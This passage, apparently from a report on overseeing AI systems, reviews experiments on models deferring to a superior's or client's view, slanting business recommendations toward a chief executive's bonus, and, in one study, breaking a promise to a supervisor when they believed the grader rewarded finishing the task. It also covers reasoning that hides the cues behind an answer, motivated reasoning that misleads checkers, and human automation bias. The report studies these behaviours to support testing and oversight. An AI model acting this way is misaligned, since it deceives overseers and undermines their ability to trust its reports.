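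The finance chief's request for a lower figure would worry an auditor most, because smaller reserves raise the client's reported profit, but it moved only 2 of the 371 estimates. The six commercial models also rarely lowered their estimates when the partner or the fellow associate asked (10 of 538 trials). They raised them more often, in 25 per cent of trials at the partner's request and 19 per cent at the associate's, against 4 per cent after the control message. At the partner's request, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate in 2 per cent of trials and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50 per cent, so even models from the same developer need separate tests.

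Two open-weight models revised their estimates in whichever direction the partner favored. Gemma 4 31B lowered all 38 of its estimates when the partner called them too high and raised all 38 when the partner called them too low. Qwen3.8 27B lowered 43 of 48 in the first case and raised 44 of 48 in the second.

Some messages also hinted at a reward for the associate whom the model was assisting. The partner mentioned a coming promotion round, and the finance chief mentioned a job with the client. These hints made the models yield less often. They yielded in 52 of 1,484 trials, compared with 194 when the extra sentence was about something irrelevant, such as an office move. When the finance chief hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to a more senior person in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 for the irrelevant sentence. When the partner hinted at promotion, the GPT-6 models did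 so in 72 per cent of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

Wang observes that the models behaved alike where professional rules are explicit and differently where the rules leave room for judgment. Auditing standards do not count a client's opinion as evidence, but they treat a partner's review comment as a legitimate input. Human auditors in older experiments yielded to both superiors and clients, but they can be compared with the models only indirectly, because superiors in those experiments gave blunter instructions and Wang tested no people. Wang's experiment also covers a single task and does not explain why the models behaved as they did.

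### Reading the audit figures as a test

An evaluator can use the same design to check another model. The evaluator first subtracts the control rate, because a model may revise an estimate just because someone asks it to look again. The commercial models raised 25 per cent of their estimates for the partner and 4 per cent after the control message, so the partner's view accounts for about 21 percentage points. The table gives the differences for the partner and the finance chief.

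| Models | Partner wants lower | Partner wants higher | Finance chief wants lower | Finance chief wants higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six GPT-6 and Claude models | 2.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.6 | 91.7 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 18.8 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 0.0 |

The second step is to challenge the model's estimates in both directions, calling some too low and others too high. An evaluator who only called them too low would find the commercial models fairly easy to sway, and one who only called them too high would find them very hard to sway. Qwen changes its estimate about 90 per cent of the time whichever way the partner disagrees, so its revised estimate reflects the partner's opinion much more than the account.

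Movement in only one direction is harder to interpret. The commercial models seem to defer to colleagues inside the firm, mainly when deferring is also the cautious choice, which here means a higher reserve. If they became more cautious whenever anyone challenged them, the finance chief should also have been able to raise their estimates, but that request had almost no effect. Gemma raised its estimate for almost anyone and lowered it mostly for the partner, so it may combine general caution with deference to authority. Changing who makes the request is therefore a useful third step. Granite's results are too uncertain to interpret because only 16 of its trials qualified.

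The wording of the control message also affects the result. Parikh asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat, and compared a neutral question with one ending in "right?". The models answered yes to the neutral question 31, 48 or 71 per cent of the time, depending on how Parikh worded it. The average effect of adding "right?" also depended on that wording, ranging from a 1.4-point to a 17-point fall in agreement. An evaluator should keep the control as close as possible to the message under test, as Wang did by matching each hint of a reward with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

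A model can also improve its answer by changing it. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a challenge with no new information can help models correct themselves if they have room to reason before replying. Wang avoided this ambiguity by starting from estimates that were already right. If a test includes wrong first answers, the evaluator should count corrections separately from correct answers that the model abandoned.

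### Stating the overseer's view before the model answers

In Wang's experiment, the model gave an estimate before being told what the partner thought. The loan committee's model would have the committee's preference before it read the file, which is closer to Tetlock's experiments with audiences whose views were known or unknown.

Evidence about one situation may not carry over to the other. SycEval, a test published in 2025, seemed to show that models give way more often when an objection comes before their answer than after it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that some of SycEval's early objections named a particular answer when the matching late ones did not. When both kinds named an answer, models gave way less to the early objection in three of five comparisons. These were small models, and one still gave way more to the early objection in one format.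 But the reversal is a reason not to assume that models, like people, defend a position more firmly once they have stated it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also reports that a stated opinion and a bare challenge act through different parts of a model, which is another reason to test them separately.

The simplest test is to ask the system the same question with and without the overseer's opinion. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3.6-27B was asked whether someone was wrong not to tip when collecting food. Its answer was no in 14 of 15 replies to neutral versions of the question, but yes in 4 of 5 when the user added that they thought the person was in the wrong. This example was chosen to illustrate sycophancy, so it doesn't show how common such shifts are.

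In Parikh's experiment, agreement rose by an average of 24 points over the neutral question when the user said they had already settled on one option, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh tested both options in every pair, so the models' own preferences cancelled out. Many of the newer models agreed less when a question ended in "right?" but more when the user stated a preference. GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement fell by 28 points in the first case and rose by 48 in the second. A model can therefore pass a test that uses one familiar leading phrase and still fail when the overseer says what they think. However, agreeing with someone's choice of cat name does no harm, so the 24 points may overstate how far models would bend on a question that evidence could help answer.

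So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, studied a business decision in which the overseer's interest was known but nobody stated a view. Eight models recommended how much a company should spend on projects such as research. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was just above or just below that target. The instructions described the model as reporting to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

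When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 per cent of the project's budget, and models that reported to the auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3 per cent. So and Imas attribute the 3.8-point difference to the reporting line, but the evidence for it is borderline (p = 0.065, one-sided). Two further results support this attribution. The bonus had no detectable effect on equipment decisions, which could not change operating income. In a follow-up with four models, the bonus increased the recommended cut by 12.2 points when it went to the model's own supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive. The models were mostly older or smaller than Wang's, and three of the eight did not recommend larger cuts when their chief executive's bonus was at risk.

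The overseer's wishes may change how a model presents a result more than the result itself. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), Balani and Panda gave requests for statistical analysis an editorial slant. The model misreported the facts in only two of the combinations of slant and data they tried, but its tone shifted far more widely. An evaluator who compares only the final recommendations would not notice when a model reaches the right conclusion but overstates the doubt about it.

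### Which questions make models give way

A model that keeps its answers under pressure on easy questions may still adopt its overseer's view on hard ones. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The user first asked each question neutrally, then pushed a particular answer three times. The researchers tested 13 kinds of pressure, from plain repetition to false appeals to authority and displays of despair.

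The type of question mattered most in predicting which conversations would end in agreement. The full statistical model scored 0.523, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Leaving out the type of question lowered the score by 0.485, leaving out which AI model was answering lowered it by 0.139, and leaving out the type of pressure lowered it by only 0.009.

Models adopted the user's answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about facts they could easily check. On logic puzzles, they did so in 6.4 per cent of conversations when one clue was enough to rule out the user's answer and in 29.7 per cent when it took several. Models endorsed the user's side in 13.1 per cent of conversations about disputed policies and in 77 per cent of those about personal choices.

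Giving way on a hard puzzle often reflected a lack of ability. Models adopted the user's answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations about hard puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5 per cent of those about puzzles they could not. The researchers compare the models in the second group of conversations to people who follow others because they are unsure of the facts. When two of the models ran again with maximum reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle. But one of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, endorsed personal choices about as often as before (89.6 per cent, down from 91 per cent).

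A bank that finds its model yielding to a stated view on complicated files should therefore first check whether the model can handle those files when nobody states a view. If it can't, a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting may help. Otherwise, the problem is closer to conformity. The user in the conversations had no authority over the model, so the figures could be different for a real overseer.

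### Models that side with their grader

An overseer can also be an automatic grader, and a model can learn during training what the grader rewards without anyone stating it. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the developer's intentions will behave the same way as one that aims only for a high score, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart by watching them work.

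Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving the grader and the developer conflicting preferences. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

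The researchers first tried documents about one authority at a time, but models tended to infer that the other authorities wanted the same thing. They also avoided stating the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model may recognise that as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise. A version from early in training broke it 40 per cent of the time if its documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent of the time if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew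 from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests when other researchers trained it. When the grader and another authority preferred different styles of code, this model shifted towards the grader's style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

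These results come from short tasks and one main training run, and the o3 versions were not the model that OpenAI released. Training on invented documents might also have changed the model in ways other than what it learned about its grader. Still, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, so good behaviour under review may not reliably predict behaviour when nobody is checking. Most organisations can't retrain a model to run this test, but they can ask the developer whether it has run one.

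### Testing the loan committee's model

The bank can run a simpler test with 100 old applications, including some whose evidence is scattered through the file. It gives each application to the model in three separate conversations, so that nothing carries over. In the instructions for the first, the bank tells the model that the committee's chair expects an approval. In the second, it tells the model that the chair expects a refusal, and in the third, that the committee has moved to a new meeting room.

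Suppose the model approves 50 applications after the sentence about the room, 58 when the chair expects approval and 41 when the chair expects refusal. These shifts in both directions suggest that it follows the chair. If the figures were 50, 51 and 38, it would have shifted mainly towards refusal. The bank could then rerun the test, attributing the same expectations to a trainee instead of the chair. If the model refused just as many loans, it would probably be responding to any sign of doubt and not to the chair's authority. Models can answer the same question differently by chance, so the bank should run each version several times. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its settings.

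The bank should also try putting the chair's opinion in the file as an official note. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that a single note endorsing a wrong answer, from a supposedly verified source, reversed 45 to 88 per cent of correct answers in seven of eight models. A model trained not to flatter its user may still defer to an opinion in a document.

If the model follows the chair, the easiest remedy is to leave the chair's opinion out. This is more practical than hiding it from staff, because the bank controls what the model reads. The bank also has to check any memory of earlier conversations and any past decisions the model can look up. If the overseer's interest must stay in the file, a specific instruction may help. When So and Imas told four models that the chief executive's bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, the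 extra cuts fell from 9.7 to 1.9 per cent of the budget. Asking the models to consider all stakeholders made little difference.

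## Getting an AI system's reasons before or after its decision

Leaving the chair's opinion out of the instructions removes one influence on the loan committee's model, but the committee may still want to know what led to each recommendation. It can ask the model for reasons before or after the recommendation. Asking people for reasons first helps because someone who has taken a position tends to look for support for it. The order also matters with a language model because it generates text in sequence, so reasons written after a recommendation cannot have influenced it.

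### What each order allows

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, then selects one and adds it to the text. Each token can therefore be influenced only by the text that comes before it.

Suppose the model reads a loan file x and writes a recommendation a and reasons r. The probability of the whole reply is a product of two parts, where the vertical bar means "given":

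- Recommendation first: p(a | x) × p(r | x, a)
- Reasons first: p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

In the first line, the recommendation depends only on the file. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of AI systems that act on what they see, describes reasons given after the decision as an explanation of "an already committed decision". In the second line, the recommendation can also depend on the reasons, so good reasoning can improve it and a mistake in the reasoning can make it worse.

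When a model gives its reasons before its decision, the reasons can affect the decision, but they may not. Suppose a model analyses the same loan application repeatedly, and its analysis is favourable half the time and unfavourable the other half. If it approves the loan 90 per cent of the time after a favourable analysis and 10 per cent of the time after an unfavourable one, the analysis largely determines the decision. If it approves the loan 70 per cent of the time after either, the analysis makes no difference, even if it is well written.

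Many current models also write out long reasoning before the reply that the user sees. If the committee asks one of these models for its recommendation before its reasons, the model may already have worked through the file. The reasons it gives after the recommendation are then a second account of how it reached the recommendation, and they can differ from the first.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether the order of verdict and explanation affects the verdict. They used posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged 100 of these posts twice, once giving the verdict first and once giving the explanation first. Changing the order changed 22.8 per cent of the verdicts. When the models judged posts three times under identical conditions, their verdicts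 were inconsistent on 8.3 per cent of the posts.

Part of that gap may come from the choice of posts, because the 100 contained an unusually large share of close cases. Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt also changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts, so the order may be one of many details that can change the verdict in a close case. The order affected the overall mix of verdicts much less than it affected individual verdicts. The models blamed one party alone in 71.0 per cent of cases when the verdict came first and 67.2 per cent when the explanation came first. Since the quarrels have no agreed right answers, the experiment cannot show which order is better.

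### Whether reasons written first do any work

To find out when a model reaches its answer, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, partway through their reasoning and made them answer at once. They also trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from the numbers inside its network. Third, they had another AI model read the reasoning so far and judge whether it had reached an answer.

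On general-knowledge questions that mostly required recall, the interrupted answers and the probes accurately predicted the final answer from the start, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. Much of the remaining reasoning looked like deliberation but changed little. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate, so the written reasoning seemed to help the model reach its answer. Ending the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80 per cent on the easier questions and up to 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

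A routine loan file may be more like the easier questions. The model's reasons for refusing an applicant with no income could be sound, even though it would have refused without writing them.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a simpler decision, whether a model should use an outside tool such as a calculator. In two small models, a probe could usually predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Given one case where the model went on to use a tool and one where it didn't, the probe identified which was which more than 90 per cent of the time.

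The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. The models' reasoning often justified the reversed decision. In one case, a user asked a model to play a song, but the only tool available set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music, but after the alteration its reasoning concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

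This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the models decided before reasoning. The researchers kept up the push while the models were reasoning, so it could have affected the decision through the reasoning as well as before it. A probe can also predict a decision because the question makes it predictable, just as an experienced officer can guess a committee's decision from the first page of a file.

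In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested probes that read the middle of a model's reasoning. Just before the model mentioned a wrong option it was considering, a probe could identify that option 97 per cent of the time, but the eventual answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. A probe may therefore detect the next word rather than a settled choice. In a different model and task, however, the final answer was easier to identify than the option about to appear.

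In other cases, the decision seems to form during the reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one model reasoned before deciding whether to intervene. Until near the end of that reasoning, it gave little sign of its decision beyond what the text alone would predict. In a version that decided without reasoning, the decision was readable from the start.

A hint about the wanted answer can make a model's written reasoning steps matter less to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares reasoning on 100 questions with and without a cue suggesting an answer. The cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the result, even on the 37 questions where the model would have given the suggested answer anyway. If the loan model's instructions mention what the chair expects, its recommendation can stay the same while most of the analysis above it stops affecting that recommendation.

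### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that actually produced the decision, whether the decision was good or bad. Nobody can list every factor behind a model's answer, so researchers usually add one themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They wrote prompts with features that favoured a particular answer, such as an expert's suggestion, and found that these features changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, using hints, on models trained to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases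 in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote "I don't see any hints in this question".

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with a cue pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the cue as having influenced its answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the cue.

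Five kinds of cue added text to the question, which produced 498 × 5 × 12 = 29,880 answers. The cue changed 10,276 of them, or 34 per cent. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of these, a faithfulness rate of 69.7 per cent. In the other 3,115, Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as not admitting that the answer depended on the cue, although some of it did mention the cue.

The faithfulness rate is calculated only from answers that the cue changed, because otherwise there is no influence to disclose. A model whose answers rarely change in response to cues can therefore still have a low faithfulness rate.

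Young also used a second counting method, which accepted any explanation containing certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The table compares the two methods.

| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
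| Hidden labels give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's row is the most relevant to an overseer whose views are known. Nearly every explanation mentioned the professor, but only about half acknowledged relying on the professor's opinion. A model can write that the professor favours an answer and then argue for that answer as if it had reached it independently. Anyone running this test should decide beforehand whether a mention alone counts as acknowledgement.

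The rates also varied between models, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to size. They depend on the test too, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in the 2025 study, perhaps because Young's cues were more explicit. The kind of cue may also matter. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A committee that planted only misleading cues could easily overestimate how often its model acknowledges cues in general.

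Most users read the reply and not the reasoning before it. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the reasoning and the reply for words connected with the cue. In 55.4 per cent of the 10,506 cases influenced by the cue, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply. They appeared in both in 32.4 per cent of cases, in neither in 11.8 per cent and only in the reply in 0.5 per cent. GPT-OSS never used them in a reply, although they appeared in its reasoning in 93 per cent of cases.

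The search was crude because its list included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "source", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long text than in a short one. The gap may therefore be smaller than it looks, but it is still large enough that a bank that can see the reasoning should read it as well as the reply. These results come from open-weight models available by early 2026, and newer commercial models may do better or worse.

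### When reasoning works towards a conclusion

An explanation can pass the planted-cue test and still be a poor guide to a decision's merits. Motivated reasoning starts from a desired conclusion and emphasizes the evidence that supports it over the evidence that doesn't. Howe and Carroll (2025) point out in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that a written record of such reasoning could be completely faithful, because the model did go through those steps, and still mislead readers.

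Researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs until it produces them more often, to create motivated reasoning in a small model, Llama 3 8B. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending a smaller benefit now over a larger one later, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them to fit what it had learned to recommend. In another setting, a model trained to comply with harmful requests justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so lead to social change.

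Howe and Carroll next asked an untrained copy of the same model to check whether replies followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, the checker caught a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning misled a stronger checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on at most 2 of about 60 replies. This is a reason for a committee to have someone check some recommendations against the file before reading the model's argument.

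The prompts in most of these settings asked the model to give the answer it thought was right before going through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer. When the researchers dropped that request, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, pushed a model towards a conclusion more directly. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B that tracked whether the model agreed with a statement, and they strengthened or weakened it while the model answered questions with known answers. When they pushed the model towards the wrong answer, its reasoning went from sound to flawed. For example, it supported the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by writing that "i" comes before "h". When asked about toads and frogs,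 it stressed their differences if pushed towards "no" and their shared classification if pushed towards "yes".

The pressure changed the model's final answer whether it reasoned before or after answering. But the researchers applied the pressure inside the network, which users cannot do by typing. The experiment shows that a model's reasoning can follow from a conclusion, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

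Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, applied pressure that could arise in ordinary use. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, and called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. Models often switched when given an expert's opinion, but the most effective cue was to fill in an answer as though the model had already given it and then ask the model to explain its reasoning.

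In Young's test, telling models that they had chosen an answer in an earlier conversation changed only about 11 per cent of answers, the lowest rate of the five cues. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but an answer that appears in the model's own part of the conversation may influence it much more than being told it gave that answer earlier. A form that already contains a recommendation and leaves the model to fill in the reasons presents the answer in the first way.

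### How models hold to a first answer

In people, defensive bolstering follows from having taken a position in front of others. The nearest parallel in models comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a certain city, gave it advice supposedly from another model of stated accuracy, and then asked for a final answer. In half the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". This comparison is impossible with people because they would remember their first answer.

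Gemma 3 12B, the main model, changed its first answer in 13.1 per cent of trials when that answer was visible to it and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, these rates were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer, although this gave it no new information.

The team checked whether the model was simply copying its first answer. In an easier task, they replaced that answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it in 74.5 per cent of trials, so its choice still depended on the question. When they told the model that the first answer had come from a different model, the effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2 per cent of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

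The model's behavior only partly resembles bolstering. It gave no reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have searched for supporting ones, and it did not give too much weight to advice that agreed with its answer. But contrary advice moved its confidence about two and a half times as far as probability theory would justify when its first answer was hidden, and twice as far when it was visible. A model can thus be biased toward its own answer and still overreact to objections. This may be why other experiments disagree about whether models yield more before or after they have answered.

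GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see, but these are old models now. Kumaran (2026) later found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that models' stated confidence reflects their commitment to an answer more than the chance that it is right. A loan committee should therefore give little weight to a model's stated confidence of 95 per cent in a recommendation it has just made.

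If the committee wants a file reviewed again, it could start a new conversation and leave out the first recommendation. If the recommendation has to be included, attributing it to another system might reduce the AI's attachment to it, as it did in the latitude task.

### Rewarding honesty separately

Sometimes a model's reasons can only be collected after the fact, for instance when it has already finished a long job. Training usually gives one reward for the whole reply, so admitting a shortcut could lower that reward, which creates an incentive to slant the explanation. Some training also makes explanations less candid.

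OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that conflict. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any doubtful points. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can earn reward by admitting it without losing any for the answer.

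OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that did not have those lengths, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. Because that is a share of all cases, the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It concealed or overlooked one violation in ten if it broke instructions in 44 per cent of cases, and four in ten if it broke them in 11 per cent.

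In a further experiment, the researchers used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions, so that either could earn reward by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. The answers got worse as the model being trained learned to do this, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and used small-scale training. Most missed confessions occurred because the model was confused, for example by an ambiguous instruction, or had not detected its mistake. Rewarding honesty does not fix these problems. Confessions also reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

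Confessions have a more basic limit for the loan committee, because they cover whether the model followed its instructions, not why it chose one recommendation over another. A model that leaned towards the chair's view broke no instruction unless the bank had told it not to do so. The bank could explicitly instruct the model to disregard the chair's opinion, and the confession would then cover whether it did. But a model that has no access to what influenced it can honestly report that it complied, even if the chair's opinion swayed it.

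### Arranging the loan committee's requests

The committee has good reason to ask for the evidence on each side first and the recommendation last, because an analysis written after the recommendation can't inform it. The committee can go further by splitting the work between two conversations. In the first, the AI system reads the file and writes an analysis with no recommendation. In the second, it sees only that analysis and makes the recommendation.

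In the notation used earlier, the recommendation's probability becomes p(a | r), so it can depend on the file only through the written analysis. A reviewer could then change one fact in the analysis, such as the borrower's income, and see whether the recommendation changes. However, anything the analysis leaves out can't inform the recommendation, and the AI system could still slant the analysis towards a conclusion in the first conversation. None of the studies described here tested this arrangement, so the bank would need to use old files to compare its accuracy with that of a single conversation.

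The bank can also use the previous section's test, in which the instructions mention the chair's expectations, to measure how faithful the explanations are. Suppose the model refuses 100 old applications, and 36 of the refusals become approvals when the instructions say that the chair expects approval. In a second run without that sentence, 6 refusals become approvals by chance, so the sentence probably accounts for about 30 of the 36 changes. If 12 of the explanations for the 36 approvals acknowledge the chair's view, the simple faithfulness rate is 12/36, or 33 per cent, and the rate corrected for chance is 12/30, or 40 per cent.

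At either rate, the explanations for most of the influenced recommendations would not reveal the influence. The committee would learn more about the chair's effect by comparing recommendations made with and without the sentence than by reading the explanations.

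## Making the human overseer of an AI system answerable too

Suppose the loan committee's model recommends a refusal, with an explanation, and a loan officer reads it and clicks "accept" or "override". The officer is the model's overseer, and can protect applicants from its mistakes only by noticing them. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if the officer accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation.

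### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result from it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

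In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Across eight flights, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave wrong advice about six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

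Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events the aid missed, while students without it overlooked 0.2 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet on average they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that 82 per cent of its recommendations were right when 94 per cent were.

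The aid still raised the total score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid got 83.0 right and the others 71.9. Subtracting these from the totals shows that on the 12 events where the aid failed, students with it got about 5.7 right and the others 11.8. An organisation that checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss that people with the aid were much worse at catching its mistakes.

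AI advice can have the same effect on experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

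*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found that experts usually showed little or no automation bias on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find the bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The survey suggests that much of the bias may come from having no reason to check the system's output, in which case accountability ought to help.

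### What the overseer must answer for

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias*, using a similar flight task and an imperfect aid. Some students did not have to answer for their performance. Each of the others was accountable for either their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how fast they responded or how well they tracked the target.

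Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy, but not when they were held accountable for speed or tracking. A bank that holds its officers accountable for how many files they clear in a day should therefore not expect them to check the model more carefully.

The result is less certain for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a simulated flight with similar opportunities for error, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an employer can make pilots feel accountable by demanding explanations.

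Checking also has limits. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who know about it and follow the machine anyway. Accountability could get the first group to look at the evidence, but the second group has already seen it and may think the machine's judgment is better than their own.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

The closest recent experiments do not quite show whether people use AI advice better when they must justify following or overriding it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost eliminated people's willingness to leave a question unanswered. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right.

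When people were paid for right answers, they asked for the AI's advice less, overrode it more and answered more accurately, though they still left far fewer questions unanswered than people who had no AI. Accountability similarly improved accuracy in the flight task, but the people paid for right answers did not have to give anyone reasons.

Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), did ask for reasons, but for the earlier decision of which AI system to use. Their 468 participants chose a system for a task such as hiring or credit scoring. The most accurate system was right 95 per cent of the time but the hardest to understand, and the most transparent was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants learned that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to be able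 to justify it.

The researchers found no robust evidence that accountability led people to favour one of these extremes, as it might if accountable people prefer whatever is easiest to defend. The instruction was easy to miss, and 106 people failed a question about it. The statistical result depended on whether the analysis included those people, so the researchers declined to interpret it.

A more direct test, the registered trial *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is under way and due to end in December 2027. It varies whether people are accountable for an AI tool's errors and measures how much they rely on its forecasts. It is not yet known whether accountability makes overseers more accurate or only more cautious.

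*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* argues that clinicians who worry about defending a decision may defer more to an AI system's output. If a patient is harmed, following the system may be easier to defend than overruling it. The argument is based on related research, and nobody has shown the effect directly in psychiatry.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

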